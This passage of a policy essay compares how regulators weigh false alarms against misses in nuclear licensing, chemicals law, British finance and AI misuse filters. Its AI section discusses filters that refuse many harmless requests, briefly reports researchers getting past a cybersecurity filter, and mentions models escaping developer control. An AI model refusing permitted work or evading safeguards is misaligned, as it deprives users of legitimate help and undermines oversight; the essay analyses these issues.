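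A company with a construction permit still needs a separate licence to run the reactor, and it is not obliged to build one. For both the Tennessee Valley Authority's project and Long Mott, money is now a more immediate obstacle than the NRC. The Authority had announced no construction date when it received its permit and was still negotiating over who would share the cost. Dow, the chemical company behind Long Mott, expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027 (World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026)).

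### What made the reviews faster

Some of the improvement came before the new duty. The NRC issued the Hermes 2 permit before it adopted its new mission statement, and saved time by reusing its environmental review of a nearly identical reactor. The chief executive of TerraPower, which is building Kemmerer, said the regulator had been a concern "four or five plus years ago" but had begun to improve even then.

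Reviews sped up after the executive order. In May 2025, staff expected the Kemmerer review to take 25 months, and it took 18. But that same month the NRC also published its new guidance, reset its schedules and came under direct pressure from the White House. The president later dismissed Hanson, who was still a commissioner. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency, the president's cost-cutting office, also arrived at the agency. Because these changes came so close together, nobody can tell from review times alone how much the duty contributed.

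The loss of staff makes the comparison harder still. In the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works' *Hearing to Examine the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell testified that the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The gap later narrowed, with 68 people leaving and 55 joining between April and June 2026, according to the NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026). Fewer reviewers should mean slower reviews, unless those who remain work more efficiently or check less. Crowell also said that the agency had been able to handle applications almost one at a time, which will be impossible if as many new designs arrive as expected.

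People in the industry do credit the law. Todd Abrajano, who heads the U.S. Nuclear Industry Council, told Roll Call (*Nuclear Regulatory Commission updates processes to meet new demands*) that Congress was the driving force, and he singled out the mission statement. He knows the applicants' experience well, but he cannot observe what would have happened without the president's order.

It matters which cause was responsible, because political pressure and a duty to weigh benefits have different effects. A commissioner who fears dismissal for blocking reactors faces the same penalty for a correct refusal as for a false alarm. If *r* is that penalty and *m* is the penalty for a miss, the threshold is *r*/*m*. As with the enforcer's paperwork, the reactor's benefits do not affect the threshold. A large enough *r* would make the NRC approve a dangerous reactor of little value.

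Speed is also weak evidence of how strict the NRC's standard for approval is. A regulator can reach the same decision in half the time, and all four projects might have received permits under the old schedules. The NRC's written decisions would be better evidence if they showed that reviewers had dropped a requirement because its cost exceeded the harm it prevented, and had still refused a weak design from a politically favoured company.

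### Whether safety is suffering

Critics fear that the government is rebuilding the AEC. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supports nuclear power, told the 2026 hearing that the administration had fired a commissioner without cause and was interfering in the agency's work. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before the public sees them, and the commissioners' votes on those rules are no longer public. A steering committee of three, including one member on loan to the NRC, oversees the rewriting of the regulations, and Whitehouse wanted to know who gave it instructions. He also objected to a proposed cut of nearly a quarter in the budget of the NRC's inspector general, who would be among the most likely to discover improper influence.

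Commissioner Matthew Marzano, a former reactor operator, said that in his experience people make more mistakes when they have to hurry through complex, connected tasks. He thought the NRC risked making decisions to meet its schedule. Longstreth and colleagues, who favour faster licensing, add that many applicants are now start-ups. A company close to bankruptcy may take chances with a demonstration reactor that an established utility would not.

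The chair, Ho Nieh, replied that "there is no shadow commission" and that the steering committee only manages the project. He said commissioners make their own decisions and can reject the committee's recommendations. Elsewhere he has described "enabling" as a mindset and "not a shortcut". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which campaigns for new reactors, takes a middle position. Its president argues in *The Urgency of NRC Reform* (Greenwald, 2026) that the agency can be both fast and independent if competent people hold the senior posts and only technical experts write and review the rules. The White House's review of draft rules does not obviously meet that condition.

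Independence may also matter less than critics suppose. Joslin and colleagues point out that the Environmental Protection Agency has saved many lives while answering directly to the president, and that some independent agencies have failed to keep people safe. But the Fermi 1 permit shows what can happen when an agency's leaders commit to a project before their experts have finished reviewing it.

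The accident record will not settle the argument soon. If each of 100 reactors has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the country should expect one a century. If looser regulation tripled the risk, it should expect one every 33 years, but there would still be about a 74 percent chance of no serious accident in the first decade. The newest designs will take even longer to judge, because Dow does not expect to start its reactors at Long Mott until the early 2030s, if it builds them.

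## Chemicals law and British financial regulation

The nuclear regulator's duty to consider benefits is too new for anyone to know how courts will interpret it. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a comparable duty over chemicals in 1976, and a court enforced it so strictly that the agency stopped banning chemicals for decades. In 2023 the British Parliament gave its financial regulators a much weaker duty to support economic growth.

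### Weighing benefits under the 1976 Act

The U.S. Congress's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (2002 text) let the EPA restrict any chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. A miss is leaving a harmful chemical in use, and a false alarm is restricting a safe one. Congress wanted the EPA to guard against both errors and instructed it not to "impede unduly" technological innovation. Before restricting a chemical, the agency had to consider what people used it for, whether substitutes existed, and how the rule would affect the economy.

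This weighing was part of deciding whether a chemical posed an unreasonable risk, as the Environmental Defense Fund (2015), an advocacy group, explained while Congress was considering changes to the law. A solvent that killed ten workers a year could pose an unreasonable risk if factories used it to polish toys, but not if hospitals had no other way to sterilise their instruments.

The Act also listed seven kinds of restriction, including total bans, limits on particular uses, warning labels and record-keeping. The EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" restriction that gave adequate protection.

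### The asbestos ban of 1989

Asbestos is a natural fibre that resists fire, and breathing its dust can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 the agency banned most asbestos products in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Companies sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, in an opinion by Judge Smith (1991).

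The EPA's figures imply an average cost of $2 million to $5 million per life saved across the whole ban, but the cost varied greatly between products.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost (millions) | Cost per life (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 | $6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.6 | $4–5 | $7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.3 | $46–181 | $14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 | $43–76 |
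| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 | $72–106 |

The ban on brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives saved and cost less per life than the other bans. The court did not say how much a life was worth, but it observed that regulators rarely, if ever, defended a safety rule that cost as much per life as the ban on shingles.

### What the court required

The court objected mainly that the EPA had gone straight to the harshest restriction on the list. The agency had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in when they took effect. It had not calculated what labels or stricter workplace rules would achieve, because it believed that any exposure to asbestos carried some risk. The court replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. To justify a ban in future, the EPA would have to start with the least burdensome option and estimate the costs and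 benefits of each one.

The benefit of a ban is the number of lives it saves beyond those a milder rule would save. The EPA expected its ban on asbestos brakes to save about 102 lives. The companies argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure by as much as 90 percent. If they were right and the controls saved 92 of those lives, the ban would save only 10 more. The EPA had refused to compare its ban with the best available workplace controls, so it could not tell how many additional lives the ban would save.

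The court also objected to how the EPA discounted future lives saved. The agency reduced the value of benefits by 3 percent for each year until they occurred, but it dated them from when a worker would have breathed the dust, although cancer might take decades to appear. The court wanted them dated from the illness, so preventing a cancer that appeared 30 years after exposure would count for only about 41 percent as much. The court acknowledged that some economists and philosophers reject any discounting of lives, but it thought that discounting only the costs would distort the comparison.

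Another mistake probably hurt the agency's own case. The EPA counted only the lives saved up to 2000, and argued that unmeasured lives saved later would justify the high cost. If the ban on pipe had saved lives at the same rate for 39 years instead of 13, with no further cost and no discounting, the cost per life would have fallen from $43–76 million to about $14–25 million. The court accepted that unmeasured benefits could decide a close case, but it would not let the agency choose a short period and then use the benefits it had left out to justify almost any cost.

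### Deaths from the substitutes

The most serious gap concerned *q*, the chance that a ban itself causes harm. Companies would replace asbestos pipe mainly with PVC plastic or iron pipe, and the EPA admitted that making either one might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. In a separate case, it had estimated that PVC factories caused up to 20 cancer deaths a year. If the asbestos ban raised that number by only 2 percent, it would cause about 5 deaths over 13 years and save 3 lives.

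But the EPA also thought strict controls could cut deaths from PVC factories to one a year. The same 2 percent increase would then cause about a quarter of a death over 13 years, and the ban on pipe would save lives overall. The court left the agency to calculate which outcome was more likely, and required it to do so once a company had presented credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous.

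Brakes raised the same problem. Engineers hired by the EPA warned that replacement brakes without asbestos might not be safe in cars designed for asbestos brakes. A few more road deaths each year could have offset the cancer deaths prevented. Most new cars already had brakes designed to work without asbestos, and the court said it might have upheld a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars if the EPA had properly considered milder rules.

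The EPA argued that the ban would lead companies to invent substitutes for products that had none, and that companies that failed could apply for a temporary exemption. The court agreed that a ban can encourage invention. But the Act required the EPA to prove that a company should have to stop, and an exemption would shift that burden to the company.

### Products that nobody had invented yet

The court left the ban in force for asbestos products that companies had already stopped making when the EPA issued the rule, and for new uses of asbestos, including uses that nobody had thought of.

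The companies objected that no one could compare the costs and benefits of banning an unknown product. The court saw some merit in this but allowed the ban, partly because future products were so hard to define. The duty therefore protected shingles whose replacement would have saved few lives, but not an invention that might have been worth far more. An enforcer would mostly judge technologies that do not yet exist, so even a duty this strict could leave the enforcer's most important decisions unchecked.

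### The agency stops banning

After 1991 the EPA did not try to ban another chemical under this power, and people came to regard the Act as a dead letter, according to Rothschild (2024) in the *Harvard Environmental Law Review*. Most of the chemicals the law covered had never been tested for safety.

The EPA could still ban chemicals after the ruling. The court had returned the rule with detailed instructions, accepted much of the agency's scientific judgement and suggested which ban it might uphold. The agency could have tried again with a ban on asbestos brakes for new cars. But it had spent ten years on asbestos, whose dangers scientists understood unusually well, and could expect more trouble with less-studied chemicals.

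The threshold formula shows how this could discourage an agency. For an enforcer restrained only by its workload, the threshold was *c*/*m*, the burden of preparing a ban divided by the penalty for a miss. If a ban protects the agency from blame only when it survives in court, and *s* is the probability that it will, the threshold rises to *c*/(*sm*). If the chance of winning falls from 90 percent to 10 percent, the threshold rises ninefold. The duty also adds to *c*, since the agency has to analyse every milder option. If courts reliably upheld bans on useless, dangerous chemicals but not on valuable ones, *s* would be high only for the former. The EPA seems to have concluded that its chances of winning were poor for both.

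Under the court's ruling, a company had to offer only credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, whereas the EPA had to study the substitute, the asbestos product and every restriction short of a ban. Nobody had to produce a similar analysis to justify keeping a chemical on the market. A duty meant to correct excessive caution therefore made the EPA more likely to leave dangerous chemicals on sale. Nobody knows how many lives were lost as a result, because nobody can say which chemicals the EPA would otherwise have banned.

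### Danger first, cost second

When Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, it kept the words "unreasonable risk" but required the EPA to decide whether a risk is unreasonable "without consideration of costs or other nonrisk factors", as Schmidt notes in slides for the Society for Risk Analysis. Under the U.S. Code (2019), the agency must also ignore costs when it chooses which chemicals to examine first.

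The EPA considers costs and benefits afterwards, when it chooses a restriction. Congress also removed the phrase "least burdensome". The U.S. Code's *Prioritization, risk evaluation, and regulation of chemical substances and mixtures* now requires restrictions "to the extent necessary" to end the unreasonable risk.

Suppose that a solvent gives factory workers cancer and the EPA has three options.

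| Restriction | Cost | Does it end the unreasonable risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | $1 million | No |
| Better ventilation | $20 million | Yes |
| Ban | $200 million | Yes |

Under the old Act, the EPA could have required only the label, or done nothing, if the solvent was valuable enough. Under the new Act, it must require at least ventilation, but it can reject the ban as needlessly expensive. If ventilation did not work, the EPA would have to ban the solvent, however useful, unless it qualified for one of the Act's temporary exemptions for critical uses.

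The amendment makes it harder to hide a danger behind an economic argument, but it also makes "unreasonable" harder to define. In the threshold formula, the acceptable probability of harm depends on the benefits, so without them the agency must choose an acceptable level of risk on some other basis. Schmidt asks how likely and how severe an injury must be to justify the finding, and the Act does not give a number.

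### Two rules in the Fifth Circuit

The EPA began to ban chemicals again. In March 2024 it banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. In May it banned 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent in paint strippers, and strictly limited the other 13.

The Fifth Circuit struck down the solvent rule in September 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*. According to *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule* (Jones, 2026), the court objected that the agency had judged the chemical as a whole rather than each use separately. In 2020 the EPA had found an unreasonable risk to health in only 47 of the 53 uses, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes in *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review and Vacates Methylene Chloride* (Bergeson, 2026). In 2024 the agency restricted all 53.

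The court also rejected the EPA's assumption that workers wear no protective equipment, finding too little evidence for it. The assumption had made the solvent look more dangerous. The rule had limited average exposure over eight hours to 2 parts per million, when the existing workplace limit was 25. The EPA could go below that limit, but it had to show why it needed to.

These faults concern the evidence of danger and how closely the restrictions matched it, not the solvent's value. A court can therefore block a ban even if the law excludes benefits from the finding of danger. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, stresses that the Act requires "substantial evidence", a stricter test than courts apply to most federal rules. That test dates from the original Act, and the court also relied on it in 1991.

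Judging each use separately prevents the agency from restricting a harmless use because of a harmful one. But it can also hide the danger of combined exposure. If a worker gets 40 percent of a harmful dose of the same solvent from each of three tasks, each task looks safe, but the total is 120 percent of a harmful dose.

In November 2026, the same court left the asbestos ban in place in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (Engelhardt, 2026). It dismissed every challenge because none of the groups had properly shown that the rule harmed its members, not because the EPA had done better. The chemical industry's opening brief had addressed this in a single sentence. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (2026), by Jon Gelman, a lawyer who represents injured workers, calls it the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal. The court never considered whether the ban was justified, so the ruling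 is little indication of how a better-prepared challenge would have fared.

Politics has also changed how the EPA uses the Act. In December 2025 the court paused a case about another solvent, perchloroethylene, so that the agency could revise a Biden administration rule, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Stays Perchloroethylene Case So EPA Can Revise Rule* (2025). The EPA was also rewriting its procedure for judging risks, for the third time since 2016. *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (Hatcher, Lee and Kendrick, 2026) explains that the proposal would let the agency leave out uses and exposures that seem unlikely to be dangerous. Congress had not changed the law's wording between these rules, so a duty to weigh or ignore costs leaves an agency's leaders a lot of freedom.

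### Britain's secondary objective

Britain tried to correct excessive caution without giving companies a strong legal means of challenging regulators. After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament divided financial supervision between two main regulators. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) protects consumers and the integrity of markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, keeps banks and insurers sound. In bank supervision, a miss is letting a bank take risks that ruin it, and a false alarm is stopping a sound bank from lending.

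The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave both regulators a secondary objective, to help the British economy grow and compete internationally. The objective took effect that August, according to Freshfields (2025), a law firm. It is secondary because the regulators must pursue their main objectives first, and support growth as far as they reasonably can while doing so.

Suppose the PRA can choose between two rules for banks. The first prevents £101 million of expected losses from bank failures but costs the economy £500 million in lost lending. The second prevents £100 million of losses and costs £50 million. A regulator that weighed costs against benefits would choose the second, because it leaves society £50 million better off, while the first leaves it £399 million worse off. If safety always came first, the regulator would choose the first rule to prevent an extra £1 million of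 expected losses, and the objective would matter only when two rules were equally safe.

In practice the law is less rigid than that, because nobody can measure safety so precisely. A regulator can decide that both rules are safe enough and then choose the cheaper one. But the regulator makes that judgement itself, and if it fears blame for the next crisis, it can usually find a reason to think the stricter rule is safer.

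Parliament required each regulator to publish a report on the objective after one year and another after two. Such reports can easily show what a regulator has done, such as authorising new firms faster, but not how much lending or investment its rules prevented.

### What the Lords committee found

In May 2024, nine months after the objective took effect, the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee began an inquiry into it. The committee's report, *Growing pains* (2025), appeared in June 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *House of Lords committee publishes report on barriers to growth and competitiveness* (2025), the committee accepted that the objective had led the regulators to think more about the wider effects of their decisions. But it also found a "deeply entrenched culture of risk aversion", a phrase that the law firm Linklaters used in the title of its summary.

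HFW's *House of Lords report on the regulators’ secondary international competitiveness and growth* says the committee traced this culture partly to the repercussions of the 2008 crisis. If the committee was right, public blame for failing to prevent one very large crisis was still making regulators cautious 17 years later, even after Parliament had told them to consider growth.

The committee also concluded, as quoted in City AM's *City regulators’ growth mandate ‘pointless’ without major reform*, that the regulators "do not have a clear understanding of the cumulative burden of regulation". This is a more basic problem than caution, because even a regulator willing to weigh lost benefits cannot weigh those it has not estimated. It may judge correctly that each of 50 rules costs little, without noticing that together they keep a small bank from opening.

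None of this proves that the regulators restrict too much. Banks and insurers gain from looser rules, so they have an incentive to describe their supervisors as timid, and some caution is appropriate when a bank failure can cause a recession. The committee also examined the regulators less than two years after the new duty began, which may have been too soon to see change in a culture formed over many years. A stronger test would compare the regulators' decisions on similar applications before and after August 2023, and follow what happened to the firms.

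The committee wanted the regulators to "drive cultural change" and tailor their demands more closely to each firm, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Lords Committee report Growing pains* (2025). In October 2025 the committee welcomed the government's first steps but disputed parts of the Treasury's reply for the government, as the title of A&O Shearman's *House of Lords Committee challenges UK government response to report on growth* (2025) indicates. The inquiry closed with a debate in the Lords on March 11, 2026. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, speaking for the Conservative opposition, linked the subject to sluggishness, which she called one of the country's great problems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Secondary International Competitiveness and Growth Objective (FSR Committee Report)* (2026).

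Such criticism does penalise false alarms, but the penalty falls on the whole organisation rather than on the official who turned down a sound bank. The same is true of the threat to the American nuclear regulator's budget.

### When the benefits should count

Lawmakers can ask a regulator to consider benefits when it decides whether something is dangerous, or only when it decides what to do about it. The second arrangement keeps benefits from biasing the scientific finding. If the benchtop virus machine could start a pandemic, the public should know, even if hospitals badly need the machine. The finding would also give researchers a reason to look for a safer version, which they might not have if the enforcer had called the machine acceptable because of its value.

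But this works only if the regulator can respond to a finding of danger in more than one way. An enforcer with a full range of restrictions could find the machine dangerous and still let 20 secure hospitals use it, while forbidding everyone else to own one. An enforcer that can only ban or permit decides the outcome when it classifies the machine as dangerous, so if benefits are to count, it must weigh them at that stage.

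The compromise in the 2016 Act suits chemicals better than catastrophes. A regulator can often make a solvent acceptably safe without banning it, for instance by requiring ventilation, and can choose the cheapest method that works. But if only a ban would reduce the risk of extinction to the required level, the regulator would have to impose one, whatever benefits were lost.

### Who can enforce the duty

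American companies can ask a court to cancel an EPA rule, which gives the agency a strong reason to take their losses seriously. People who want more protection can also sue. In May 2026 another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, sent a rule on a flame retardant back to the EPA after an Alaskan community group challenged it. Judge Gould (2026), in *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA*, left the existing rule in force while the agency reconsiders it.

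Lawsuits from both sides could in principle correct both kinds of mistake, but winning does not help both sides equally. When the Fifth Circuit cancelled the methylene chloride rule, companies no longer had to obey it. A group that wins a case for stricter protection usually gets only another round of rule-making, during which people remain exposed.

In Britain, a company could ask a court to review a decision that ignored the growth objective, but it would probably struggle to win because the regulator can argue that safety came first. Enforcing the duty therefore falls mainly to ministers and Parliament. They can consider the whole economy rather than only the losses of whoever sues, but they can also lose interest, or demand more caution after the next bank failure.

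Neither arrangement does much to help people who would have benefited from something that does not exist yet. To challenge a rule in an American federal court, a person has to show a specific injury that the rule caused and that the court could put right. The maker of a banned solvent can do this if its lawyers are careful, but a dying patient cannot show that a line of research banned ten years earlier would have produced a drug to save them.

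## AI models: company misuse filters and proposed powers to block releases

A company that sells access to an AI model must decide, like the enforcer, whether to allow or block each request. A few answers could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. A miss is answering a dangerous request, and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one. Either error can hurt the company, because people it refuses can complain at once or buy from a rival, and a disaster that investigators traced to one of its answers could bring lawsuits and new laws.

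### Scores and thresholds

A misuse filter is usually a separate, smaller AI system called a classifier. It scores the request or the model's answer by how dangerous it seems, and blocks anything that scores above a threshold set by the company. If the company lowers the threshold, the filter blocks more of the dangerous requests but also more of the harmless ones.

A filter that better distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones can both block fewer harmless requests and let fewer dangerous ones through. Suppose people make a million harmless requests and 100 dangerous ones, and the filter's scores for each kind follow a bell curve. An older filter scores the average dangerous request 3 standard deviations above the average harmless one, so the curves overlap a good deal. A newer filter widens the gap to 5.

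| Filter | Threshold | Dangerous requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 1,000,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | High | 5 | 88,000 |
| Older | Low | 1 | 250,000 |
| Newer | High | 5 | 400 |
| Newer | Low | 1 | 3,700 |

Lowering the older filter's threshold prevents four misses but adds 162,000 false alarms. Switching to the newer filter with a low threshold prevents the same four misses and removes about 84,000 false alarms. Of the 3,799 requests this newer filter blocks, 3,700 are harmless, because dangerous requests are so rare. The company may have chosen the right threshold anyway, since answering 99 dangerous requests could do far more harm than refusing 3,700 harmless ones.

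### What the published refusal rates measure

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results for two versions of a filter aimed mainly at questions about biological and similar weapons. The prototype resisted attacks but refused too many harmless questions to be practical. The improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the share of real traffic that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7 percent.

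The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) refused 0.05 percent of real queries and needed 3.5 percent more computing. To save computing, a lightweight first check sends only about 5.5 percent of queries to a more thorough classifier, which decides whether to refuse them. This system was the hardest to defeat of those the paper compared, so its lower refusal rate did not come from a looser threshold.

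The two percentages are not quite comparable. The first is the increase in refusals over the same model without the filter, and the second is the share of all queries that the system would have refused, including any it would have been right to refuse. Finding the false-alarm rate would require someone to judge each of those queries, though most were probably harmless if dangerous ones are as rare as in the example. Anthropic obtained the second figure by running the system in the background for a month without letting it block anyone, so the figure doesn't show how many people would have rephrased a refused question or given up.

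### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's filters became much broader in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a new class of model, unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer systems. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. If a filter detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told.

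Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05 percent of queries. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of triggering a filter, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of requests.

The average also doesn't show who was affected. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older, weaker model. If 2 percent of sessions were about those subjects, the filter could trigger in all of them and the overall figure could still be under 5 percent. *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes basic questions about cancer that went to the weaker model. On its help page, Anthropic tells security workers to expect "high fallback rates", although Fable can help with routine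 tasks.

The number of interruptions doesn't measure how much scientists lost. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some filters removed. In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time. Its protein designers said the model sped up parts of their work about tenfold. A biologist whose questions go to Opus 4.8 loses some of that advantage. But these scientists work for the company that sells the model, and a preferred hypothesis may still be wrong, so the tests give only a rough idea of the lost benefit.

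Some of the most valuable requests are also among the most dangerous. Mythos 5 was good at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The same skill could help someone design a harmful virus. As with the wartime patents, *H* and *B* are both large, and a filter that screens only for danger will block requests for help with gene therapy as well as requests for help with weapons.

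Anthropic admitted that its filters were "stricter than would be ideal" and explained that it wanted to release the model quickly. Whether this was overclassification depends on how long narrower filters would have taken to build. If they would have delayed the release for everyone by several months, the broad filters may have been the smaller loss.

The company also planned to remove the biology filters for a small number of vetted researchers. A question is less likely to be dangerous when it comes from a known laboratory than from a stranger, so vetting lowers *p* without changing the threshold. But it doesn't help a student or a start-up outside the programme. The biology rule on the help page, which also covers the later Fable 5.1, seems narrower than the one at launch. It mentions "a large fraction" of questions with both good and harmful uses, such as those on virology, rather than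 most questions about biology.

### What the company has to lose

Users' complaints can change a restriction quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had secretly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. Researchers and developers protested within hours of the launch, and the company backed away from the policy by the next day. If users had not known about the limit, they might have blamed the model for its poor answers, much as a patient may never learn that a drug was delayed.

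Still, a company can lose far less from a false alarm than society does. If a filter stops a biologist from finding a treatment worth $1 billion, the company may lose only a subscription. Its loss from a miss is also limited, because a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than that, even if its model helps someone start a pandemic that does $10 trillion of damage. The first gap could lead the company to block too much and the second to block too little, so we can't tell from the refusal rates whether its filter is too strict or too lax.

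### Eighteen days without the model

Three days after the launch, the US government gave Anthropic a new reason to fear misuse that its filters fail to catch. Researchers at Amazon had reported getting past one of Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, and on June 12 the government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

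Anthropic concluded that the report had exposed only routine defensive work. Several weaker models found the same software flaws. One flaw came with a demonstration of how to exploit it, which every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce. If Anthropic was right, the order denied attackers almost nothing they could not get elsewhere, while cutting off all of the model's legitimate users. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. According to the company, government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that its filters were extraordinarily strong, both before and after it improved them.

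The legal think tank LawAI accepted that the order might have been wise, but objected that the government had improvised it on doubtful legal authority and without due process for the company. The Cato Institute, which favours limited government, criticised the government for using a power it had never used before after an obscure and debatable evaluation.

The order ended far sooner than most of the mistaken restrictions in the earlier cases. Users around the world had already tried the model and knew what they were missing, and its maker could test rival products to argue that the danger was not new. If a regulator blocked a model before release, no users would know what they were missing.

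The filter stayed stricter after the order ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic had just lost its best product for 18 days over a borderline case, so it had good reason to accept the extra false alarms. The episode supports the premises that misses bring punishment and that decision-makers respond to it, although Anthropic might have blocked the technique without an order.

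Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a filter failure is. It would consider how much more the failure lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could learn of it. If Anthropic's account is correct, the first factor would help a government avoid another order like the one in June. But all four factors measure danger, so a government using the scale would still need another way to count what legitimate users lose when it suspends a model.

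### A delay before training the next model

Anthropic has also slowed its own work without being ordered to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and make sure the model behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision. He considered the delay substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

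Rivals can catch up during such a delay, so the company has a strong reason not to wait longer than necessary. An enforcer that suffered nothing from false alarms would have much less reason to hurry. Customers can also use older models or a rival's in the meantime, whereas a worldwide ban would leave them no substitute. Amodei also considers the lost benefits. He thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because AI could do so much good.

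### Three bills in Congress

American lawmakers have proposed giving the government a standing power to block AI models, rather than leaving it to improvise. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for advanced models to be evaluated, and let the government stop dangerous ones.

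| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary may block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A company needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government may block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards |

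Under a law like the MONITOR Act, a shortage of reviewers could delay many models even if the regulator never refused one. Suppose companies submit five models a month and the regulator can review four. After two years, 24 models are waiting, and a new one takes six months to reach the front of the queue. By then, a foreign competitor may have released a better model.

Under the SAFE AI Act, models would have to meet the government's safety standards before a company used them, even internally. Most of the Act's measures would start after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the emergency power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement promises companies due process but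 doesn't explain how they could challenge an order. The only penalties it mentions are for violating the safety rules. It doesn't discuss whether officials must count the benefits lost through a block, or what would happen to officials who blocked a safe model. Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, said they were still taking advice on the wording.

The act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Liability brings the company's penalty for a miss closer to society's loss, which could lead it to tighten a filter that is too loose. But it doesn't change the incentives of an official who fears blame for approving the wrong model.

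### How high to set the bar

A law can also limit false alarms by setting a minimum amount of harm. The original July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) defined a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.

Anthropic showed lawmakers a draft bill that used the same amounts but set a stricter test for blocking a model. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the companies could pay, would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their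 assessment.

Minimums like these prevent officials from banning a model over a trivial danger, but they don't require officials to weigh harm against benefit. A model that might contribute to 60 deaths meets the 50-person minimum whether it would save 10,000 patients or only write better advertisements. Requiring an imminent risk could also exclude a slow danger, such as a model that lets a terrorist group begin two years of work on a virus. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic called its proposals sensible, and a company that sells models would naturally prefer a narrow power to block them.

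Like raising a filter's threshold, setting a higher bar for blocking releases would reduce false alarms but increase misses. Better testing could reduce both. Evaluators working inside a company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes and Amodei recommends, can examine a model for longer and see more of its training than outsiders can. This should improve the regulator's estimate of *p*, but the regulator would still need to decide how large a *p* to accept.

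### Would an AI enforcer have the same bias?

Software already decides which requests to block, so a global enforcer could itself be an AI system. It would have no career to protect, and its designers could specify how much each error matters. If they trained it to treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, it would apply the 1 percent threshold from the earlier formula. Outsiders could check that ratio in the training code, whereas they have no way to check how much an official fears an inquiry. The designers could also have the system estimate each proposal's benefits and adjust the threshold accordingly, which no fixed set of penalties for officials could do.

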